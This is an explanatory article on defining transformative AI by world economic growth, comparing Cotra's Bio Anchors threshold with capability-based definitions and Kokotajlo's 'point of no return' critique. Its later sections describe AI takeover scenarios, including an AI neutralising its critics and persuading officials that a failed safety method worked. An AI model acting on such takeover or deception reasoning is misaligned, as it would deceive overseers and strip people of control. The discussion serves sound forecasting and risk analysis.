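# Defining transformative AI by gross world product, and whether the definition changes the forecast

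## What transformative AI and gross world product mean

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, adopted the term in 2016, and forecasters now often use it for the event they are trying to date. This definition is too vague to forecast, so they usually add a more exact criterion. Some use a list of tasks that the AI can perform. Others use a rate of economic growth, most often growth of gross world product (GWP) at about ten times today's pace.

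The best-known forecast with an economic definition of transformative AI is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (usually shortened to "Bio Anchors"), a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Its central estimate was around 2050. By early 2026, some commentators thought the pace of AI progress had made that date implausible, while others replied that Cotra had forecast a very extreme economic event, for which a date near 2050 is still reasonable. The two sides agree on much of what has happened in AI since 2020, and much of their disagreement is about which event the report was forecasting.

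### Gross world product and its growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the final goods and services the world produces in a year. A loaf of bread is a final good, and the flour in it is not counted separately because the price of the loaf already includes it. The same total for one country is its gross domestic product (GDP). GWP is the sum of all countries' GDPs, in which trade cancels out because one country's exports are another's imports.

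The World Bank put gross world product at about $180 trillion for 2025, up from about $133 trillion for 2015, both in constant 2021 international dollars. "Constant" means the figures are adjusted for inflation, so the increase is real growth (more goods and services), not just higher prices. "International" means they are also adjusted for a dollar buying more in some countries than in others.

Going from 133 to 180 in ten years takes growth of about 3.1% a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the same rate for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also tabulates the outlook at market exchange rates, which usually produce a somewhat lower figure because they give poorer and faster-growing economies a smaller share. Writers on TAI tend to put current growth at "2 to 3%", so a tenfold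 acceleration usually appears as 20 to 30% a year.

Percentages like these are easier to grasp as doubling times. If output starts at *Y* and grows at a rate *g*, then after *t* years it is *Y*(1 + *g*)^*t*. Setting this equal to 2*Y* and taking logarithms gives the time *T* that the economy needs to double:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

For growth of 3%, this is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years.

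| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

A decade of growth at 30% a year would expand the economy as much as roughly 89 years at 3%. Multiplying the growth rate by ten divides the doubling time by only 8.9, from 23.4 years to 2.6, because growth compounds within each year. In conversation, Cotra has described the threshold as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, which means growth of 32% a year instead of 2.8%. That definition is slightly different from one set at 30%, but the difference matters little.

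### How the term got its meaning

Before 2016, people who worried about very advanced AI mostly spoke of "human-level AI", "high-level machine intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), all of which compare a machine with a person. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that such terms focus most concern on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general, although a system might change society enormously without being either. They found "transformative AI" a helpful alternative but thought it still needed separate levels for different scales of change.

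Open Philanthropy wanted a different term because it was deciding which causes to fund, and for any cause it asked how many people a development would affect and how deeply. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied that question to AI by comparing it with the most significant developments in history, which he took to be the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He argued that AI had a serious chance of matching them. For that purpose, it made sense to classify AI systems by their potential impact and set aside debates over whether a machine might have human-like consciousness or emotions.

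Karnofsky gave two definitions. Under the rough one, AI is transformative if it sets off a transition at least as large as the one that farming or industry once brought. The detailed one covers anything that fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people later come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
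- AI systems that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, without human help and at a cost similar to that of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centred on AI that advances far enough to become the main driver of such a transition.

Neither of Karnofsky's definitions includes a growth rate. The description about jobs uses wages only to measure how much work the AI must be able to do, so a system could meet it as soon as it was finished, before any employer had bought it. The description about weapons and surveillance depends on the technology's actual effects on the world. The original term therefore already mixed capability with effect. Karnofsky admitted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would "quite likely"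 meet the rough one.

Karnofsky also meant the term to be less restrictive than its rivals. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had defined a superintelligence as an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and still fall well short of that. Karnofsky wanted to include such cases partly because their risks and benefits could differ from those of a superintelligence. His other reason concerned his forecast of a 10% or greater chance of TAI within 20 years, by 2036. That forecast rested partly on there being many possible paths to TAI, some of which did not require replicating most of what a human brain does.

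In 2016, the breadth of the definition was part of the argument for the forecast. One source of evidence was a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which had asked researchers when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They called this high-level machine intelligence. The median answer gave it a 10% chance by 2024, and the mean answer by 2034. Karnofsky used this forecast as evidence about TAI, a different event, reasoning that TAI was mostly the easier target and so should arrive no later. He gave surveys little weight, however, and relied more on long discussions with a few AI researchers.

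Three years later the organisation found that most newcomers had misread the term. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, put part of the blame on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that sounds similar and usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale he charted six measures across recorded history:

- life expectancy at birth
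- GDP per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- the energy that people capture, in kilocalories per person per day
- war-making capacity, as scored by the historian Ian Morris
- the share of people living in a democracy

All six lines stay close to flat for millennia and then turn sharply between about 1800 and 1870. The Black Death, which killed around a tenth of the world's population, barely shows. The Scientific Revolution and the two world wars barely show either. The "second" and "third" industrial revolutions, implied by talk of a fourth, are also small compared with the first. The turn still appears on a logarithmic scale, so it is not just an effect of plotting exponential growth on a linear one.

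In the longer historical study behind the chart, Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social well-being, and the early figures for the other measures are rough. It is also an assumption, though a common one, that industrialisation caused the whole bend. The chart is still a good answer to people who took "transformative" to mean something like the smartphone. Only two of its six measures, GDP per person and extreme poverty, are economic in the ordinary sense, so a growth rate captures just part of the change Muehlhauser was describing.

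He added in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact within the next few decades, but saw a decent chance that developments in AI would by then have more or less "locked in" that impact. Similarly, the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. On that reading, TAI could arrive well before any jump in GWP.

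Cotra adopted the idea and made it numerical, with the tenfold rise in growth as the threshold. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, she explained why her colleagues had wanted a term that refers only to effects. Conversations about advanced AI kept running into side disputes. People would ask whether it would be a single unified program or many systems spread through the economy, as machines were in the Industrial Revolution, or what would happen if it had no feelings or could not love. The definition deliberately leaves these questions out because they don't settle whether AI will upend the world, which is what a funder needed to know.

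Filan objected that a forecaster can learn very little from a definition of this kind about what the program looks like or what it does. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback. She said that when she and her colleagues thought about strategy, they pictured one deep learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, that automates enough tasks to speed up growth as much as the definition requires. She also needed something concrete to forecast, so she estimated how much computation it would take to train one model that, copied and used everywhere, would cause the transition. She used the year in which someone could afford that computation as a stand-in for the year of TAI.

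### Compute, and the puzzle about labels

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP ("floating-point operations"), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives a figure of about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra wrote. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^25 is two orders of magnitude more than 10^23. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, whereas the world economy doubles every 23 years.

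Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress. To combine this trend with the growth in training compute, they multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute. A developer with 10^25 FLOP and methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 can train a model roughly as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2020.

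The efficiency gain is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that run from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year. Its own best guess is 10 times, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Alexander uses a threefold gain, which he multiplies by 3.6-fold growth in raw compute to get effective compute growing 10.7 times a year (the inputs are rounded). Epoch AI's two newer figures, five and ten, would multiply to 50. A single multiplier for efficiency is also an approximation, because some improvements help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that compute.

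One can use these quantities to estimate a date for TAI without forecasting GWP growth, even though TAI is defined by that growth. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to Cotra's report, describes the method as treating compute as a key bottleneck, so that a concrete quantity in FLOP can stand in for the question of when TAI arrives. Cotra's model has four main components: the compute that training would have required in 2020, algorithmic progress, the price of compute and the amount that developers will spend.

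Perhaps for this reason, people have found it easy to relabel Cotra's calculation, which she described in terms of growth in the world economy. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, presents it with a focus on PASTA, his term for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In a 2024 reading list, Open Philanthropy staff introduced the report with the question of when AI could automate the hardest and most impactful tasks that people do. Alexander calls the report's result an AGI timeline.

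All four labels may describe nearly the same machine. If so, they are interchangeable, and Cotra's critics can fairly hold her to a date for AGI. But a model that can do most research might still leave the economy growing at 5%, in which case a forecast of when the model arrives would not tell us when growth speeds up. The economic definition can affect Cotra's date only through her judgement of how capable a model must be before its widespread use would make the world economy grow ten times faster. Someone could accept all her compute estimates and still be unsure both how much the date depends on that judgement and whether the growth would follow.

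## Stating the threshold: growth rates and capabilities compared

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) defines transformative AI as software with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory" as the Industrial Revolution had. Cotra takes "as profound" to mean that the software would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable. Each part of this definition affects which systems would count, and therefore which year a forecaster should predict.

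### Cotra's definition, clause by clause

"Software" here means a computer program or a collection of programs. A thousand specialised systems that together transformed the economy would count, and so would one general system. A robot would not count by itself, though the program controlling it would.

The software must also *cause* the acceleration, which is hard to judge when there are several causes. Suppose growth rose tenfold because of AI, cheap fusion power and a wave of new factories, and all three were necessary. The definition doesn't settle whether the AI would qualify. The Industrial Revolution arguably also had several causes of similar importance.

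The factor of ten comes from comparing historical growth rates. Cotra roughly estimates that GWP grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, which shortened its doubling time from about 690 years to 70. She applied the same tenfold increase to today's growth of 2 to 3% a year and got 20 to 30%.

The analogy gives a much lower threshold if growth rates are compared by difference instead of ratio. On these figures, the Industrial Revolution added only 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and adding the same amount today would give 3 to 4%. The threshold also depends on when the Industrial Revolution ended. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term for the whole shift to self-sustaining, accelerating growth, which has continued to the present. Going from 0.1% to today's 2 to 3% is a rise of 20 to 30 times, and another rise of that size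 would mean growth of at least 40% a year. A ratio is probably the better choice for something that compounds, but the factor of ten depends on treating 1850 as the end of the Industrial Revolution, which is a convention.

Cotra drew out one consequence: if someone develops TAI in a given year, the world economy would more than double within four years. The arithmetic for the two ends of her range is:

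$$1.2^4 \approx 2.07 \qquad\qquad 1.3^4 \approx 2.86$$

Cotra is right, though only just at the low end, because doubling in four years takes growth of at least 18.9% a year. Her claim also assumes that growth jumps to its new rate at once. If growth instead rose from 3% to 8%, 14% and 20% in successive years, the economy would be only 52% larger after four years. The historical acceleration took about 150 years, so the numerical threshold requires a far more sudden change than the phrase "at least as profound" does. Cotra acknowledged that this was a very extreme standard and noted that most economists consider even 6% annual growth in GWP implausible this century.

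### What the deployment clause does

The deployment clause is the assumption that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. It makes the definition about the growth a system *could* produce, so GWP might still be growing at 3% on the day TAI arrives.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, separates three dates: when someone creates TAI, when people deploy it, and when it transforms society. It considers the gaps between them very uncertain. The deployment clause ties Cotra's forecast to the earliest of these dates, so she didn't have to predict how quickly hospitals or building firms would adopt it.

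Suppose a developer builds a system that can do any desk job as well as a skilled employee, but costs $1,000 an hour to run. It meets most capability definitions but not Cotra's, because few employers could use it at a profit, so even ideal adoption would hardly affect growth. Now suppose the cost falls to $1 an hour, but cautious managers and old contracts keep the system out of most workplaces. GWP still grows at 3%, so anyone waiting for 20% growth in the statistics would conclude that TAI had not arrived, even though it may have under Cotra's definition.

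The "may have" is needed because someone still has to work out what full use of the system would do. The system can't lay bricks, and the economy might run short of electricity or raw materials long before growth reached 20%. Cotra's threshold therefore falls between a test of capability and a measured outcome. Examining the system alone won't show whether it passes, and neither will the growth figures, at least until adoption is complete.

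The clause is also vague. It is unclear, for example, whether prescribing drugs counts as a profitable use if the law forbids AI systems to do it. It also does not specify how long companies would need to build whatever the software requires, such as data centres and robots. The four-year doubling suggests that Cotra had a short period in mind. In her interview with Filan, she described a model that, "if you dropped it into the world today", would lead the economy to double within a couple of years and keep accelerating.

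"Today" matters in that description because weaker AI may speed up the economy before transformative AI exists. If growth had already reached 6%, a literal tenfold acceleration would mean 60%. Cotra's explicit range of 20 to 30% suggests she meant ten times the growth rate of 2020. But then a system could push the world over the threshold while adding little to what earlier systems had done. In that case, it makes more sense to apply the definition to all AI software together, which its wording allows.

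### Other thresholds for the same kind of event

Some alternatives don't use growth, while others require less of it. One of Karnofsky's 2016 tests concerned paid work. His 2021 post, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, focused on the automation of research. Economists have since proposed a threshold based on productivity. The table compares these with Cotra's definition and two others.

| Threshold | What would count as meeting it | Must the economy have changed already? |
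|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth (Cotra) | Software that would raise GWP growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable | No, but full use must be able to produce the growth |
| Practically irreversible change | AI with the potential to change most important aspects of life and society in a way nobody could undo | No, and the change need not be economic |
| Half of paid work | AI that can do the tasks behind most 2016 full-time jobs or over half of world wages, unaided, at about the cost of employing people | No |
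| PASTA | AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology | No |
| AGI | AI that can do everything a person can do; weaker versions ask only for the level of a typical skilled adult | No |
| Faster productivity growth | AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least 3–5 times its historical average | Yes |

The test of practical irreversibility comes from *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes three levels of transformation. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it, even with the knowledge and resources that exist by then. Electricity passes because removing it now would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life by disrupting healthcare and trade. The QWERTY keyboard more or less passes too, so the paper also considers how broad a change is. Nuclear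 weapons permanently altered one domain, relations between great powers, while electricity altered most of daily life. The agricultural and industrial revolutions went further and changed the nature of civilisation.

The paper uses "transformative AI", without a qualifier, for AI that could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life and society. AI as important as electricity would qualify, even though, according to the paper, electricity did not change the long-run trend in measures of human well-being as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's threshold belongs at the paper's highest level. Two people could easily give dates for "transformative AI" that are decades apart because one meant AI as important as electricity and the other meant AI that makes the economy double every three years.

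In 2021, Karnofsky defined TAI as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He believed one kind of AI that could do this was PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which could be a single system or a collection of systems. PASTA is much easier for a forecaster to picture than a growth rate, and it covers the activity most likely to speed itself up, since better technology includes better AI. Whether it would also speed up economic growth is a separate question, because discoveries may still have to wait for clinical trials, new factories and customers.

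Conversely, AI that took over driving, cleaning, accounting and most other jobs might meet the test of doing half of paid work while leaving the hardest research to people. It would fail the test for PASTA, and whether it met Cotra's test would depend on how much and how quickly output rose.

Thresholds based on a share of tasks have another weakness, because the set of tasks changes as technology does. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an early draft of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's research agenda, observes that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people performed in 1800. By that measure, transformative technology arrived some time ago. The part of Karnofsky's test that refers to the jobs of 2016 avoids this problem, because later changes in the labour market don't alter the threshold.

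### How much growth the productivity threshold requires

The published version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), sets nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, one of which is growth. According to a blog summary by the technologist Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper defines TAI by growth in total factor productivity (TFP) of at least three to five times the historical average. TFP growth is the economic growth that remains after accounting for increases in hours worked and in capital such as machines and buildings. RAND, a research organisation, treats TFP growth as the best available proxy for pure technological progress.

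This is a much lower threshold than Cotra's, though the different units make that hard to see. If capital keeps pace with output, as it roughly has in the past, tripling TFP growth also triples the growth of output per hour. Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* reports that US productivity growth recently rose from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. Three to five times the earlier rate would be 4.5 to 7.5%, about a quarter of what Cotra's definition requires. An economy growing at 7.5% doubles in a little under ten years. The rise to 2.2% is an acceleration of about 1.5 times, which the group calls "hardly unprecedented" and which may owe little to AI.

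The two thresholds could come apart in a less obvious way. In the standard textbook model, with a constant number of workers and capital growing in step with output, the growth rate of output *g* depends on TFP growth *a* and on the share of income that goes to owners of capital, *α*:

$$g = \frac{a}{1-\alpha}$$

With a capital share of one third, TFP growth of 3% gives output growth of 4.5%. But AI that replaced most workers would also raise the capital share. With a capital share of 90%, the same TFP growth would give output growth of 30%. The economy would then grow mainly by building more machines to do the work, and AI could meet Cotra's threshold while only just reaching the economists' threshold. The formula is a simplification that may not hold during so large a change, but it shows that one can't convert a productivity threshold into a GWP threshold without assuming how much human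 work the AI replaces.

### AGI, and how the word has weakened

Most capability definitions are versions of artificial general intelligence. Cotra told Filan that TAI was slightly broader. She thought a "virtual human", able to do a remote worker's tasks about as well, quickly and cheaply as a person, would be enough to transform the economy, but she did not think it was strictly necessary. A transformative model could have gaps and be somewhat less capable than a person overall if it was superhuman at other things. A model far less capable than a human in many respects would not be enough.

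Other writers use "TAI" itself for a capability, and a stronger one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses it for AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans and so, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. The paper then lists forecasts of TAI's arrival from 2027 to 2047, including a survey of AI researchers and a date of 2040 from Cotra's model. Not all of these forecasts are for the event the paper defines. Cotra's definition requires AI that can multiply world growth by ten, even if it isn't better than people at everything. Forecasters in a list like this can appear to disagree about the speed of AI progress when some of the difference comes from forecasting different events.

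Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a performance scale that includes a weaker version of AGI, "Competent AGI", which does better than at least half of skilled adults. According to Convergence Analysis, the researchers thought this level best matched many earlier ideas of AGI and might bring rapid social change. An AI at that level could still be worse than the specialists who do most of the difficult work in any field.

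More recently, Cotra has argued that the everyday meaning of AGI has become "more and more watered down". In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, she described a panel of about ten people at the DealBook conference in New York. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands. Later he asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight expected it to create more. Cotra was in neither majority, so at least six of the other nine must have given both answers.

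The two answers can both be right, since employers might be slow to adopt such an AI, or customers might prefer to deal with people. But when Cotra asked some of the panellists about the tension, they instead questioned what AGI meant and suggested that "we kind of already have" it. She thinks that if people count a chatbot as AGI and see that the world looks much the same, they conclude that AGI doesn't matter much and expect the next 25 years to bring roughly as much change as the last 25.

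A growth threshold is harder to dilute in this way because it is a fixed number. But it makes the definition depend on how much AI will raise growth, which is the question people disagree about most. Wiblin put the range of informed opinion on AI's effect at its peak between an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year and total growth of 1,000% or more. People that far apart could agree on exactly when AI will outperform every human expert and still give completely different dates for TAI in Cotra's sense. In the same interview, Cotra used a capability term for her own forecast, expecting "top-human-expert-dominating AI" probably in the early 2030s. The phrase, which she credits to Ryan Greenblatt, means AI that outperforms the best human expert at any task one can do remotely from a computer.

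### Choices that any definition has to make

A forecaster has to decide whether one model must transform the economy alone or many can do it together. Cotra told Filan that her date might be too late because she based her calculation on a single model. She said a set of specialised models, helped by some conventional programming, could transform the economy before anyone could train a single model capable of it.

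The choice between the world and a leading country can matter even more. If a country producing 15% of world output, roughly the American share, started to grow at 30% a year while everyone else continued at 3%, world growth would at first be only about 7%. GWP growth would take nearly ten years to reach 20%, and by then the country's economy would have expanded about thirteenfold. The date of the event would therefore differ by about a decade depending on whether it was defined by that country's growth or by GWP growth. In Cotra's definition, the deployment clause removes most of this gap because it assumes profitable use in every country from the start.

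Whether a threshold is met also depends on whether it is set as a growth rate or a level. A century of growth at 1% a year multiplies output by 2.7, and growth at 20% does the same in about five and a half years. Only the faster path meets a threshold for the growth rate, though both end at the same level. Replacing half of paid work is a level of capability, and its effect on output might be a single large gain. If the displaced workers all moved into the other half of the economy, output might roughly double, which would take growth of 19% a year over four years but only 3.5% a year over twenty. A public statement organised by Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and others, on which McKendrick (2026) reported, distinguishes size from speed in warning of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

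Finally, a definition can require either the potential for change or actual change, and a small difference in wording can switch between the two. The definition in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* covers AI "with potential to lead to" irreversible change. Convergence Analysis adapted earlier definitions to cover AI that "causes" such change, which suggests that AI doesn't qualify until the change has happened. That threshold is easier to check against data, but it may come too late to be much use to someone who hopes to prepare for TAI.

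The best definition depends partly on the question. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, the three economists behind the productivity threshold, asked contributors to a September 2025 conference to start from a capability instead. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes it with a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that match or surpass the world's brightest minds in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The contributors had to assume that this technology existed and work out what would follow in their own areas. A growth definition would have been useless for that purpose, because if TAI is defined as whatever makes the economy grow at 20%, it causes that growth by definition and there is nothing to work out.

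## Checking that growth marks the event one cares about

A clear threshold can still mark the wrong event. Open Philanthropy wanted a date for TAI so that it could decide what to fund beforehand, so the most useful date is the last one at which money and research can still change the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that it could easily come years before the world economy speeds up.

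Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return would probably come before the day an AI system seizes power, perhaps when a developer deploys the system or finishes training it, or even years before that if weaker systems have already sent things off course. He also expects people to lose influence gradually, so "point" is a simplification. Cotra's definition was among those he criticized, though he thought it much better than another common choice, the first year in which GWP doubles.

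### Why the two dates can differ

Kokotajlo asked what besides AI might accelerate world growth in the next twenty years or so, and thought fusion power, space mining and 3D printing were all unlikely to. So if growth speeds up, it will probably be because AI gained certain capabilities some time earlier. For the same reason, he distrusted attempts to predict when TAI will arrive from long-run growth trends, such as David Roodman's model of GWP. He compared such attempts to extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

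A point of no return caused by AI would also come some time after the capabilities behind it. But these may be different capabilities, and the lag may be different too. Let *C* be the year in which the necessary capabilities arrive and *L* the lag before their effect, with *g* for growth and *p* for the point of no return. The number of years by which the point of no return comes before faster growth is then:

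$$(C_g + L_g) - (C_p + L_p) = (C_g - C_p) + (L_g - L_p)$$

Suppose both sets of capabilities arrive in 2035, a takeover takes two years, and growth speeds up after six. The point of no return would come in 2037 and faster growth in 2041, so anyone waiting for the growth figures would be four years late.

Cotra's deployment clause changes this result by excluding most of the growth lag, *L<sub>g</sub>*. In the example, TAI in her sense arrives in 2035, two years before the point of no return. But the clause does not correct for a difference between the capabilities needed for a takeover and those needed to speed up growth. If AI could carry out a takeover by 2031 but could not speed up growth until 2035, the point of no return would be in 2033, and Cotra's date would be two years after it.

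Kokotajlo admitted that his arguments "aren't conclusive" and that faster growth might come before the point of no return. He put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two to coincide, who would have to show that the capabilities are closely related and the lags similar. That seems fair, but anyone confident that the point of no return comes first has the same burden, and Kokotajlo relied on a list of scenarios to support that order.

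### Losing control while growth is still normal

In one scenario, AI systems carry out a political or military takeover. The skills this takes may be easier to develop than those needed to accelerate a whole economy, and the takeover itself may be quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, while accelerating the economy could mean designing new products and robots, testing them and building factories to make them, all in competition with established firms.

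The AI might not have to take over a government. Kokotajlo thought neutralising the people trying to stop it would be enough, because delay would then favour the AI. If its developers' safety method had failed, the AI would only need to persuade those in power that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably already be saying so.

In another scenario, rival superpowers are in something like a cold war and keep their best AI to themselves. The technology could speed up growth, but nobody can buy it. In a third scenario, AI is very capable but very expensive. Replacing workers across the economy requires AI that costs less than they do, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single brilliant AI adviser.

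Kokotajlo later added a scenario he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for early warnings about AI, in which regulation keeps AI from changing the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* reports that some people similarly expect governments to block innovation in housing and medicine by any AI that isn't politically revolutionary. A commenter on the post suggested looking for other measures of AI's impact and asked which ones would have shown that computers were replacing typists, since GDP did not.

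The deployment clause deals with some of these cases much better than others.

| What happens | Why growth has not sped up | Does the deployment clause answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| A takeover succeeds while companies are still building factories and robots | Deployment takes years | Mostly: the AI already counts as TAI if full use would produce the growth soon enough |
| A takeover succeeds using skills that are easier to develop | The AI can't yet do enough of the economy's work | No |
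| Governments hoard the technology | Businesses can't buy it | Yes |
| The system costs too much to run | Few uses are profitable | No |
| AI persuasion tools ruin public debate about AI risk | Persuasion adds little to output | No |
| Someone uses AI to cause a global catastrophe | Destruction may take less capability than growth | No |
| Regulation keeps AI out of large industries | The law forbids profitable uses | Only if a forbidden use counts as profitable |

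In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo rejected even the definition of TAI as AI that could double the economy in four years "if deployed". He thought most of the risk from AI came from scenarios in which the point of no return comes before growth speeds up, and that attention to GWP was holding back better forecasts. His case against Cotra's definition is weaker than his case against the growth statistics, though, because hoarding and slow deployment are objections only to the statistics.

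### Objections to the argument

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can end human control, so growth should accelerate at least somewhat before control is lost. Kokotajlo replies in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (the version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website) that usefulness alone isn't enough. To accelerate growth, by which he meant 9% a year or more, as he explained in a comment, AI has to automate a larger share of human tasks than technology normally does. If that share is 30%, AI may well have learned enough by then to open at least one route to the point of no return. The 30% is illustrative, and the reply depends heavily on which tasks AI learns first, but it does show that AI could be in thousands of products while the economy still grew at 3%.

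A related objection is that major commercial uses of AI should at least come before the point of no return, so their absence in 2020 was some evidence that this point was not close. The objector suggested tracking the value of AI companies instead of GWP, and Kokotajlo agreed that the market value of the leading AI projects was a significantly better measure. This concedes a lot, because it means an economic indicator could give useful warning. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they can rise before AI has produced any of the output that GWP measures.

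Others defended GWP because it is concrete and easy to measure, and because any proxy for the point of no return will be imperfect. Kokotajlo thought that choosing the right event mattered more than defining it precisely, and hoped people would find better proxies.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose work the post also criticised, told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate first. He argued that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. If he is right, the actual growth lag is short, and the deployment clause assumes away very little. But quick deployment would not help if the capabilities for a takeover arrived first.

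Matthew Barnett, who also forecasts AI, supported Kokotajlo's side by quoting a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They write that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer require costly restructuring and may even reduce output and employment at first. Kokotajlo called this "an excellent point". It is a good reason not to wait for the growth figures, but it mostly concerns the growth lag, so it does little to undermine Cotra's definition.

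Another commenter was about 80% confident that language models would *not* push annual GDP growth above 20% within ten years, but also about 80% confident that risks from AI persuasion would materialise in that time, for example by influencing major political outcomes. The commenter had used long timelines for growth as part of their case against short timelines for AI in general, until Kokotajlo's post persuaded them to treat the two separately.

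The distinction matters for the recent dispute over Cotra's report. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, complained that Open Philanthropy had let timelines of about 30 years control its funding. Barnett replied by quoting Cotra's definition in full, and said that a median of around 2050 was still reasonable for an event that extreme, though his own was around 2045. That is a good defence of the forecast's accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast was a good guide for a funder, because the point of no return could still be in 2035 even if Barnett is right about 2045.

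### Conquest before growth: the case of 1700

Kokotajlo also looked for a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet on the GWP chart he used, output in 1700 seems to be on the same trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

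In the year 1000, it was unclear whether any one culture would dominate the world. By 1700, Kokotajlo argued, it was fairly clear that Europeans would, and others could do much less about it than in 1500. Those other cultures passed the point of no return before the growth of the Industrial Revolution. Christiano once said a slow AI takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

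This case is harder for the deployment clause to handle than the scenarios about hoarding or delay. European conquest relied on ships, guns and navigation, and it is hard to believe that using these everywhere would have made the world economy grow ten times faster. The capabilities for conquest came earlier than those for industrial growth.

Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in Europe. He used population estimates, which are a rough guide to output before industrialisation:

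| Period | Population growth per year, UK | Population growth per year, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. Kokotajlo pointed to single centuries in which the world economy had grown about as quickly, but Christiano answered that the rate had to be sustained to matter. At 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1000, the world economy would have grown about 4,000-fold, while the usual rough estimates are nearer 50-fold.

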